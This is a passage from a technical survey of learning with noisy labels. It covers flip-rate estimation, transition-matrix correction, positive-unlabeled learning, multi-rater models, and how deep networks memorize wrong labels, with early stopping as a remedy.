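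In the experiments, the flip rates and weights were also chosen by the resulting classifier's accuracy on held-out noisy labels. This may work in small samples, but with plenty of data it would undo the correction, because accuracy on noisy labels is highest with the cutoff at 1/2. A learner who does not know the rates has to find them another way.

### What the labels reveal about unknown rates

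In the photograph example from the first section, between 10% and 70% of the labels are "wolf", depending on the kind of photograph. If the true share of wolves is unknown, any ρ₊ up to 0.3 fits these labels with any ρ₋ up to 0.1. For each such pair, the implied clean posterior (η̃(x) − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) stays between 0 and 1, so the data can't rule the pair out. The correct cutoff could therefore be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. Knowing that a quarter of the animals are wolves narrows this range only to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the uncertainty affects only photographs inside the range, because the best answer for the others is the same for every pair.

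In 2013, Scott, Blanchard and Handy proposed an assumption, mutual irreducibility, that singles out one explanation. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) developed it further. Suppose every kind of photograph is at least a fifth as common among wolves as among huskies. We can then describe the wolf photographs as a mixture of 20% ordinary husky photographs and 80% something else. Noisy labels can't show whether that 20% consists of husky-like wolves or mislabeled huskies. Mutual irreducibility assumes that neither class can be described as such a mixture with any nonzero share of the other.

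Two bell curves with the same width and different centers satisfy the condition, because each class outnumbers the other by any factor far enough out on its own side. If one curve is wider, the condition fails, because the wider curve contains some share of the narrower one. At twice the width, that share is 26% when the centers are two of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart and 0.1% when they are six apart. A small violation causes only a small error in the estimated rates.

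The condition is equivalent to saying that some items are certain, or as close to certain as one likes, to belong to each class. This gives a simple way to read off the rates. An unmistakable wolf loses its label with probability ρ₊, and an unmistakable husky gets the label "wolf" with probability ρ₋, so

ρ₊ = 1 − (highest value of η̃) and ρ₋ = (lowest value of η̃).

In the example, these are 30% and 10%.

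The data can't refute this assumption. Blanchard and colleagues proved that for any two distinct groups of noisily labeled items, exactly one explanation satisfies it, namely the one that attributes as much of the uncertainty as possible to label errors. If the photographs are ambiguous and all the labels are correct, the learner will still infer flip rates of 30% and 10% and wrongly move the cutoff to 0.4. Blanchard and colleagues also list four properties that a general method for removing noise should have, including treating both classes alike and not changing its answer abruptly when the noise changes slightly, and prove that only a method that chooses this explanation has all four. That is a good reason to use it as a default, but whether any photographs show unmistakable wolves depends on the animals and the cameras.

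### Estimating the extremes

A function's maximum and minimum are hard to estimate from a sample. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator of this kind has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all distributions. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) recommends a flexible model, because a linear logistic model can produce probabilities near 1 whatever the flip rates. It also suggests using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the extremes to limit the influence of outliers.

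Blanchard and colleagues found this approach unreliable. In their test with handwritten 3s and 8s, 10% of the items carrying one label and 25% of those carrying the other were mislabeled, but the estimates from the extremes were 10.7% and 5.6%. Their alternative, which searches for a set of items that is common under one label and as rare as possible under the other, gave estimates of 13.3% and 25.7%. Menon and colleagues had better results from the extremes with a neural network. On a handwritten-digit task with flip rates of 20% and 40%, the classifier's error was 4.06% with estimated rates and 4.05% with the true rates, compared with 3.63% after training on clean labels.

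Blanchard and colleagues also applied both estimators to a nuclear detector that distinguishes neutrons from gamma rays. Pure samples of either are almost impossible to obtain, so they labeled particles by flight time, which is shorter for gamma rays. Their alternative method estimated that 1.0% of the "gamma ray" labels and 6.4% of the "neutron" labels were wrong, while using the extremes gave 1.5% and 0.07%. The true rates are unknown, but the physics of background radiation suggests that the "neutron" labels should have the higher error rate, as the alternative method estimated.

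### Two measures that need no flip rates

Menon and colleagues showed that a learner doesn't need to know the label error rates if the goal is to minimize the balanced error or maximize the AUC, rather than to minimize the overall error. The balanced error is the average of the classifier's error rates in the two classes, so each class counts equally however rare it is. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures ranking as the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one.

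To see what noise does to the AUC, let a be the share of "wolf" labels that are wrong and b the share of "husky" labels that are wrong. Draw one photograph from each labeled group. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b) both labels are right, and the first photograph gets the higher score with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability ab both are wrong and the order is reversed. Otherwise both photographs show the same species, and each is equally likely to score higher. Adding these up gives

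noisy AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2.

With equal numbers of wolves and huskies and flip rates of 30% and 10%, a is 12.5% and b is 25%. A true AUC of 0.90 then appears as 0.75, and one of 0.95 appears as 0.78. The balanced error follows the same equation, so a true 10% appears as 25%. The noise doesn't change how either measure ranks the classifiers, so a learner can train as if the labels were clean.

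For the balanced error, the best cutoff on η(x) is the overall share of wolves. Since η̃ is a linear function of η, the corresponding cutoff on η̃ is the overall share of "wolf" labels, which the learner can count. When the classes are the same size, the balanced error equals the ordinary error, so Bakshi and Maity's theorem makes an exception for that case.

Menon and colleagues proved that the balanced error is essentially the only measure based on the two error rates for which this works under arbitrary contamination. But the balanced error is not always suitable. If a disease affects 1% of people, the classifier with the lowest balanced error flags anyone whose probability of having it exceeds 1%. That may be right for a cheap screening test but not for a decision to operate. A good AUC does not determine the cutoff, and minimizing the overall error again requires knowing the noise rates.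 Noise also reduces accuracy in finite samples. On a spam-filtering task, flip rates of 20% and 40% in the two classes raised the balanced error from 6.9% to 10.5%.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Sometimes only one class is mislabeled. Suppose a clinic has diagnosed 40% of its patients who have a disease, and every diagnosis is correct. Treating "undiagnosed" as a noisy label for "healthy" gives ρ₋ = 0, ρ₊ = 0.6 and η̃(x) = 0.4·η(x), so the correct cutoff for η̃ is 0.2. A learner that keeps the cutoff at 1/2 would classify every patient as healthy, because even patients who are certain to be sick have only a 40% chance of being diagnosed.

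Only one rate is still unknown, so the learner needs only some patients who are certain to be sick. The highest value of η̃ is then 0.4, the diagnosis rate. Since 12% of all patients have a diagnosis, the share with the disease is 0.12/0.4 = 30%. If no patient's symptoms ever make the disease more than 80% likely, the highest value is 0.32 and the estimate rises to 37.5%. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes how du Plessis and colleagues removed an upward bias from earlier estimators of this share, but if no patients are certain to be sick, no estimator can recover the true share from these labels alone.

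In another version of the problem, the learner has a list of sick patients and a separate random sample of the whole population. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the standard formula for the risk:

risk = π × (average of ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ over sick patients) + (average of ℓ₋ over everyone),

where π is the share of sick people, ℓ₊ the loss if the person is sick and ℓ₋ the loss if the person is healthy. The last term treats everyone as healthy, and the first corrects this for those who are sick.

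Like the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, this formula is right on average but subtracts a term, so a flexible classifier can make the estimate too low by overfitting. If a classifier memorizes the data, labeling each patient on the list "sick" and each person in the random sample "healthy", its estimated risk, counting errors with π = 0.3, is 0.3 × (0 − 1) + 0 = −30%. Practical methods therefore keep the healthy people's part of the estimate from falling below zero.

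Confusing the two versions also causes errors. In the clinic, removing the diagnosed patients from the records leaves 18 sick people in every 88, or 20.5% instead of 30%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that applying the two-sample formula to the remaining records gives a biased estimate, and that the bias does not shrink as the data grow. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that the learner needs a minimum number of each kind of example, however many it has of the other, and that both minimums grow as 1/ε².

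All of these methods assume that the labeled positives are a random selection of all positives, but clinics usually find severe cases first. Suppose the clinic has diagnosed 60% of its severe cases but only 5% of its mild ones. A learner that takes the highest value of η̃ as the diagnosis rate will set the cutoff at 0.3 and classify every mild case as healthy, even those with unmistakable symptoms.

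## From 2017: estimating how labelers err when the truth is unseen

With two classes, a learner can correct for class-conditional noise using two flip rates. Ten classes have 90 such rates, one for each way of mistaking one class for another, and 100 classes have 9,900. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) extended the correction to transition matrices of any size. It describes two ways to use the matrix and a way to estimate it from noisy labels alone.

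### Correcting the losses or the predictions

Suppose a new group of annotators recognizes every husky but takes 20% of wolves for huskies and half of all coyotes for wolves.

| | Label reads "husky" | Label reads "wolf" | Label reads "coyote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True husky** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **True wolf** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **True coyote** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One photograph shows a husky with probability 0.1, a wolf with probability 0.3 and a coyote with probability 0.6. The sum of the rows, weighted by these probabilities, gives the chance of each label: 16% for "husky", 54% for "wolf" and 30% for "coyote". The most common label is therefore "wolf", even though the best answer is "coyote".

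Backward correction is the many-class version of the two-class unbiased loss. It multiplies the list of losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T. Here that inverse has rows (1, 0, 0), (−0.25, 1.25, 0) and (0.25, −1.25, 2). If the classifier predicts "coyote" and the loss counts errors, the original losses for the three labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the corrected losses are 1, 1 and −1.

| Answer | Loss if label is "husky" | Loss if label is "wolf" | Loss if label is "coyote" | Average for the photograph |
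|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 1 | −0.25 | 2.25 | 0.7 |
| Coyote | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Each average equals the true probability that the answer is wrong, so the learner picks "coyote".

The inverse exists only if no row of T is a weighted sum of the others. If annotators labeled coyotes exactly as they label wolves, for example, those two rows would be identical and the labels could not distinguish the animals. If the rows are only similar, the inverse has large entries that magnify chance variation in the labels. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming somewhat less noise.

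Forward correction changes the predictions and does not require inverting T. The network estimates the clean posterior, the training program multiplies that estimate by T, and the loss compares the result with the given label. For the photograph above, an output of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) becomes predicted label probabilities of 16%, 54% and 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted label probabilities match the real ones, which happens only when the network outputs the true clean posterior. After training, the user omits the multiplication by T and uses the network's output directly.

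The guarantee for backward correction covers every classifier and any loss, while the one for forward correction covers only the classifier with the lowest expected loss and requires a network flexible enough to represent the clean posterior. Forward correction still did better in most of the experiments, and Patrini and colleagues suspect that the matrix inversion in backward correction causes numerical trouble. The next table gives percentage accuracy when 60% of the labels in the affected classes were wrong (40% for film reviews).

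| Data | Clean labels | No correction | Backward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 67.4 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 66.7 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| Film reviews | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

With the true matrix, forward correction came within about three points of training on clean labels. With an estimated matrix, it lost 32 points on the digits and was worse than no correction on CIFAR-100. Correction can fail even with the exact matrix, a problem that *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) examines.

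### Reading the matrix from unmistakable items

Patrini and colleagues estimate T by first training a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find the item with the highest predicted probability of having that class's label, and use the predicted label probabilities for that item as the class's row of T. This works if the item is an anchor point, meaning that it is certain to belong to the class. An unmistakable coyote, for example, gets the three labels with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which is the third row of T. The method extends the two-class approach of reading the flip rates from the highest and lowest values of η̃.

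If even the clearest coyote photograph has a 20% chance of showing a wolf, its label probabilities are 0.04, 0.56 and 0.40, and the learner concludes that only 40% of coyotes are labeled correctly. More data would not change this estimate. *Beyond Images* (2022) points out that anchor points are harder to find when the items' recorded features are low quality.

The method also needs each label to be more common on its own class than on any other. In the CIFAR-10 test with 60% flips, most cats were labeled "dog" and most dogs "cat". The photograph most likely to be labeled "dog" therefore shows a cat, and the learner swaps the two classes. In the CIFAR-100 test, 60% of the images in each class had the label of the next class in its group, so the same mistake could affect all 100 classes. That probably explains much of the collapse, though Patrini and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-100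 has too few images per class.

Even when anchor points exist, the estimate of a whole row depends on the predicted probabilities at one item. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that, in the worst case, the error of such a prediction shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of attributes and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With 20 attributes and α = 1, halving the error takes about four million times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

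De Juan and colleagues therefore average over a group. They train a classifier to score how likely each item is to carry a given label, accept the highest-scoring items from a separate sample, and count the labels in the accepted group. For three classes and a fixed group of 10,000 items, the sampling error in any entry of the row is at most 2.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A smaller group can be purer but has a larger sampling error. If no group is pure, the estimate stays biased however many labels the learner collects.

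### The smallest enclosing triangle

With three or more classes, a learner can sometimes find T without any anchor points. An item's noisy-label probabilities are an average of the rows of T, weighted by its clean posterior. If we plot these probabilities for three classes, every item lies in a triangle whose corners are the rows of T, so the learner has to estimate the corners from the points.

Many triangles enclose the same points. A larger one implies more accurate annotators and more ambiguous photographs. In *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues choose the smallest triangle, a method known as volume minimization. They use forward correction to train the network and the matrix T together, and add a penalty that grows with the volume of the shape spanned by T's rows. Like mutual irreducibility, this attributes as much of the uncertainty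 as possible to label errors.

The smallest triangle is the right one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". With three species, this holds if, for each pair, some photographs rule out the third species and make one of the pair more than two-thirds likely, and others do the same for its partner, so no photograph has to identify a species with certainty. But if every photograph leaves each species at least a 5% chance, a triangle with 72% of the true area also encloses all the points, and the learner overestimates the noise. With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment that ends at the smallest and largest values of η̃, so the method again needs anchor points.

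*A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* (Lin, Pi and colleagues, 2023) treats the methods with and without anchor points as versions of one problem, finding the smallest T that encloses the label probabilities. Both kinds of method therefore underestimate the noise when a few overconfident predictions fall outside the true triangle, because the learner has to fit a larger triangle to enclose them.

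### Several labels for each item

If several people label each item, their disagreements contain information about their error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. Their model gives each rater a separate transition matrix and assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes say nothing about another's. The estimation alternates between two unknowns:

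1. Take the majority answer for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's matrix by comparing that rater's labels with the guess.
3. Recompute the probability of each true answer for each item, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the two classes are equally common, and each rater errs equally often on both. Comparing each rater with the majority vote gives estimated accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%. The two weaker raters are overestimated because their own votes count toward the majority. By the fourth round the estimates are 88%, 81% and 71%, and they approach the true values over many more rounds. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but a bad starting guess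 can lead to a solution that is not the best one.

In this simple case, a direct calculation gives the same answer. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, a rater with accuracy a has a correlation of 2a − 1 with the truth, so the three raters have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If their errors are independent, the correlation between two raters is the product of their correlations with the truth:

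- First and second rater: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- First and third rater: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Second and third rater: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

An employer who sees only the labels can measure these three numbers and work backward. For the first rater,

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the second rater and 0.16 for the third, and so accuracies of 80% and 70%. The negative square roots fit equally well and would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The employer therefore has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

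### When raters make the same mistakes

Now suppose the second and third raters learned from the same faulty manual. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but they are both wrong on 15% of the items, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. This raises their correlation from 0.24 to 0.60. The first rater's errors remain independent of theirs, so the other two correlations stay the same.

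| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate with the shared manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best rater now appears to be the worst, because the calculation treats the extra agreement between the other two as evidence of accuracy. A method that weights raters by these estimates would favor the manual's mistakes. The error is undetectable from the labels, because three accuracies can reproduce the three correlations exactly.

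A fourth rater makes a partial check possible. If all four err independently, the products c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ are equal, where c₁₂ is the correlation between raters 1 and 2, and so on. If two of them share mistakes, the products generally differ. But the products are also equal if all four learned from the manual and differ only through independent slips. The estimates then measure how closely each rater follows the manual. In the extreme case, three copies of the careful rater who knows no medicine would appear 100% accurate.

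### Three labels are necessary and sufficient

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, ask how many labels per item are needed to identify T when the matrix may differ from item to item. They assume that an item's labels are independent given its true class and all follow the same matrix. They also assume that the labels are informative, meaning that the rows of T for the classes the item could belong to are linearly independent. If at least two classes are possible, three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix.

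Two labels per item are not enough to determine the error rates, because different rates can produce the same frequencies of label pairs. The first version of the paper, Liu (2022), gives an example with two classes. In one case, 70% of the true labels are positive and annotators flip 20% of both classes. In the other, 80% are positive, and annotators flip 24.2% of the positives and 7% of the negatives. In both cases, about 62% of single labels are positive, 46% of pairs are both positive and 22% are both negative. A third label distinguishes the cases, because all three labels are positive 36.1% of the time in the first and 34.8% in the second.

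The proof that three are enough uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. Under the theorem, three independent observations that depend on a hidden variable with K values determine the model if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K + 2. Informative labels have rank K, so the sum is 3K, which is large enough whenever K is at least 2. The solution is unique only up to a renaming of the classes.

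*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* does not require linearly independent rows, so it needs more labels, 2C − 1. For ten classes, that is 19 labels instead of 3. Both results also concern exact probabilities. Three labels from a single photograph are far too few to estimate them, so in practice a learner has to pool many items that share a matrix.

### Neighbors and features in place of extra raters

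Most training sets have only one label per item. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, get the other two from an item's nearest neighbors. They compare items by the internal features of a neural network, and assume that each item and its two nearest neighbors have the same true label, a condition they call clusterability. They then count how often each combination of one, two and three labels occurs. For two classes, if p is the share of class 1 and e₁ and e₂ are the flip rates of the two classes, the probabilities that one, two or three labels all read "1" are

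p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₂,

p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₂²,

p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³.

That gives three equations for three unknowns. Zhu and colleagues proved that the corresponding equations for any number of classes have only one solution if T is invertible and items in each class get the correct label more often than any other label. The learner doesn't need to know which class a cluster belongs to, and can use ordinary items as well as unmistakable ones.

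To test the assumption, they counted how often an item and its neighbors had the same true label. With features from a network trained on correct labels, the share was at least 99.9%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network had already fitted the correct labels of those same images. With features learned from labels that were 40% wrong, the share was 80% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100.

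Neighbors with different true labels add disagreement, which makes annotators look less accurate than they are. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If annotators mislabel a whole cluster of similar photographs in the same way, the neighbors' labels agree, and the learner treats those labels as correct.

Liu and colleagues found that features can also replace extra raters. If an animal's ear shape, tail length and call are independent of each other within a species, each provides evidence about the species, as another rater's label would. When all items share one matrix, a single noisy label per item is enough, provided there are at least as many such features as classes and each feature is informative. When the items fall into G hidden groups with different matrices, 2GK − 1 features are enough for K classes, or 59 for ten classes and three groups. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix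 Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) similarly applies Kruskal's theorem to images with several tags, using the noisy tags for other objects as the extra labels.

Real features are rarely independent within a class. For example, a large wolf tends to have both a long tail and a deep call. Liu and colleagues tested the neighbor method on CIFAR-10 with 30% class-conditional noise, using three sets of features. The average error in an entry of T was 14.5 percentage points with features learned from noisy labels, 4.4 with features learned without labels, and 3.7 with features designed to vary independently. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning features without the noisy labels.

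### Matrices that vary from item to item

A single matrix can be a poor summary of real errors. If annotators mislabel 10% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurry ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the pooled flip rate of 25% is wrong by 15 points for every photograph. Patrini and colleagues may have seen this effect with a million clothing images from the web. They had both a curated and a noisy label for 50,000 images, so they could measure T directly. Forward correction still raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the 50,000 curated labels alone gave 75.2%. De Juan and colleagues defend the single matrix as a simplification that has worked in practice even where the noise may vary.

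The direct remedy is to estimate a separate matrix for each region of similar items. Zhu and colleagues tried this with 60% instance-dependent noise. Using 300 local matrices raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.7% to 77.4%, but using five lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.0% to 49.8%, probably because each matrix had 10,000 entries to estimate from only 10,000 images.

In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) try to learn what the matrix depends on. They split each item into a noise-resistant part that determines the true class and a noise-sensitive part that affects the annotators. In a photograph of an animal, these might be the animal's shape and the lighting. If the split is right, the matrix varies only with the noise-sensitive part, and Li and colleagues prove that a learner who recovers that part can identify the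 matrix.

However, the proof does not show how to recover the two parts without knowing any true labels. Li and colleagues train two networks together and treat the labels that the networks predict confidently as correct. This works if mistakes are harder to learn than correct labels. But if an annotator calls every wolf in the snow a husky, the mistake is easy to learn, and the networks would soon predict those wrong labels confidently.

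## From 2017: deep networks that can memorize wrong labels

The guarantees for empirical risk minimization assume a class of classifiers too limited to memorize every mistake in the training labels. In 2017, researchers reported that deep networks can memorize all of these mistakes, and can also learn well when incorrect labels vastly outnumber correct ones.

### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016, presented at a conference in 2017). On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a network with about 1.65 million weights learned all the random labels. It classified 9.8% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fit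 the training set perfectly, but it classified 85.8% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct items with d attributes. Their construction projects the items onto a line so that no two coincide, then bends the network's output just before each item. Setting the bends in order along the line gives each item the right value without changing the values of earlier items. About 102,000 weights would be enough for CIFAR-10.

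These results make the usual capacity bounds uninformative, because a class that can fit any labels on the training set has a VC dimension at least as large as the sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple class would have failed to fit the random labels, leaving a high training error. This answers the possible objection that the networks are effectively simpler than their size suggests.

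When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit every training label. The error on new images rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels increased.

### Diluting correct labels with random ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the number of correct labels fixed and added random ones. With 100 random labels per correct one, a four-layer network still recognized 91% of MNIST handwritten digits. With ten, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five random labels per correct one, an 18-layer network included the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

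A random label is sometimes right by chance. If an image of a digit has one correct label and 100 random ones, about 10 of the random labels are also correct, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10. In general, with α random labels for each correct one, the correct digit's share of the labels exceeds each wrong digit's share by 1/(1 + α). Classical theory predicts that the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this lead, and the results roughly agree. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23, compared with a predicted factor of (51/11)², or about 21.

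Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured errors on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. They skewed the noisy labels toward the classes most easily confused with the true one, toward those least easily confused with it, or according to a random ordering of the classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Because these errors depended only on the true class, the correct label was still the most common one for every kind of image in nearly all the tests.

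Differences in experimental design explain most of the apparent conflict. Fully random labels contain no information about new images, so no learner could have exceeded 10% accuracy. In the diluted data, the correct label was still more likely than any other, and there were enough labels to show this. Most of the dilution tests also made perfect memorization impossible, because they repeated the same image with different labels. The networks could not have succeeded just by learning each image's most common label. With 100 random labels added to each correct one, the correct digit is the most common label for only about one image in six, so the networks had to combine evidence from many similar images.

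In a further test with 2,500 correct labels, Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on new images instead of repeated ones, and accuracy was essentially the same. A network could have memorized those labels one by one, so we still need to explain why it also learned the shared pattern.

### Shared patterns are learned before exceptions

This happens because of how gradient descent adds up the influence of individual examples. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of wolves, 80 labeled "wolf" (+1) and 20 mislabeled "husky" (−1). A simple model scores each photograph by adding two weights, one for the wolf's shape, which appears in every photograph, and one for the background, which appears only in that photograph. Training starts with every weight at zero and reduces the squared error in small steps.

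In the first step, 80 labels push the shape weight up and 20 push it down, for a net push of 60. Each background weight gets a push of only 1, from its own photograph. With a step size of 0.001, the scores develop as follows:

| Steps | Correctly labeled photographs | Mislabeled photographs | New wolf, new background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 470 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.59 |

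After 50 steps, the model classifies all 100 photographs correctly, including the 20 with wrong labels. The background weights take about 470 steps to grow large enough to reproduce the wrong labels.

Real networks show the same order. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. During training, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell at first, then climbed to 100%.

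### What theorists have proved about early stopping

This order suggests stopping training before the network learns the exceptions. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this works for large networks on a particular family of data sets, even if a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. While the weights are still close to their starting values, gradient descent fits the correct labels and is almost unaffected by the wrong ones. To fit the wrong labels, the weights must move much farther, which takes many more steps.

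Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, studied general two-class data, including items whose label is uncertain. They proved that shallow networks trained with the logistic loss and stopped early can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error, and that their outputs approach the true label probabilities. If the training labels are noisy, the outputs approach the probabilities of the noisy labels instead. Early stopping therefore recovers the correct label only where it is still the more common one, or where the learner knows how to correct the cutoff. The proof does not show that stopping early is necessary.

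Han and colleagues analyzed the whole course of training for a two-layer convolutional network. In their model, each item has two parts, a signal that determines its true class and a patch of random noise, much like the shape and background in the example. The signal and noise must have comparable strength, and the labels in each class flip at random at a constant rate below 1/2. At the end of a first stage, the network predicts the true class of every training item, and stopping there guarantees a low error on new items. Later it memorizes a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its error on new items is then at least half the smaller flip rate, or at least 5% if 10% of labels flip in both classes.

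The right time to stop training depends on quantities the learner does not know. In practice, people stop when accuracy on held-out labels peaks.

### When fitting all the noise is harmless

In the wolf example, memorizing the wrong labels leaves the score of a wolf in front of a new background at 0.59, because the exceptions are stored in background weights that do not affect it. But a new wolf in front of a background from a mislabeled photograph scores −0.99. Han and colleagues' lower bound relies on such cases, because their test items contain noise patches from the training set. The bound shows that memorization is harmful when new items share incidental features with mislabeled ones, but it does not show how often they do.

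Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, worked out an exact boundary for kernel methods, which score a new item by its similarity to the training items. In their setting, the similarity has a linear part, which captures the rule that items share, and a remainder that acts almost entirely between an item and itself. Let r be the strength of the remainder divided by that of the linear part, and let ε be the share of labels decided by a coin toss. Training until every label fits is better than stopping early exactly when

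r ≥ π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

For ε = 20%, which makes 10% of the labels wrong, r must be at least 1.45, and for ε = 50%, at least 5.28. A strong remainder absorbs the random labels and has the same effect on new items as a penalty on large weights in the linear part. If r is too small, the linear part fits the noise and the learner should stop early, although this gained only a few tenths of a percentage point in one case that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated. If r is above the boundary, the penalty is stronger than necessary. A kernel exactly on the boundary reaches the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time, but only once it has fit all the noise.

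The theorem assumes a linear rule, items spread evenly over a sphere, a number of attributes that grows in proportion to the number of items, and errors that are independent of the item. To see whether networks behave similarly, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained them on 5,600 correctly labeled cats and dogs and 1,400 cars randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks became worse at recognizing cats and dogs as they learned the car labels. Larger, deeper networks were most accurate after they had learned all the car labels, and their accuracy declined little afterward. The results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs, though some networks then declined visibly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová conjecture that large, deep networks do not benefit from early stopping even with many random labels, but their theory does not explain why training would give a network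 the right balance.

### Using the order to find wrong labels

The same order can help a learner identify suspicious labels. After 50 steps in the wolf example, a correctly labeled photograph has a squared error of about 0.15 and a mislabeled one about 2.3. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest loss. In Co-Teaching, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on. DivideMix keeps the suspicious images but replaces their labels with ones based on its own networks' predictions.

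Song, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, combined selection with early stopping. Their method stops training before the network memorizes many wrong labels, then resumes it on a set of examples that are almost certainly labeled correctly, updating the set as training continues. On data with real labeling errors, its test error was 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points lower than that of four other methods.

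Han and colleagues proved that selection by loss can perfectly separate correct labels from wrong ones in their model. At the end of the first stage, every correct label has a logistic loss of at most ln 2 (about 0.69), and every wrong label has a loss of at least ln 2.

Early-learning regularization, which Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps all the examples but makes it harder to abandon early predictions. For each example, the learner stores a running average t of the probabilities p that the network has predicted, and adds the penalty

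λ · ln(1 − (p₁t₁ + … + p_K t_K))

to the loss. The penalty falls as the current prediction agrees more with the average. Suppose the network has been giving a mislabeled wolf a 90% probability of being a wolf. Cross-entropy with the label "husky" pushes the score for "wolf" down with a force of 0.9, while the penalty pushes it up with a force of 0.4λ. If λ is above 2.25, the early prediction wins.

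### Why these methods weaken when errors form a pattern

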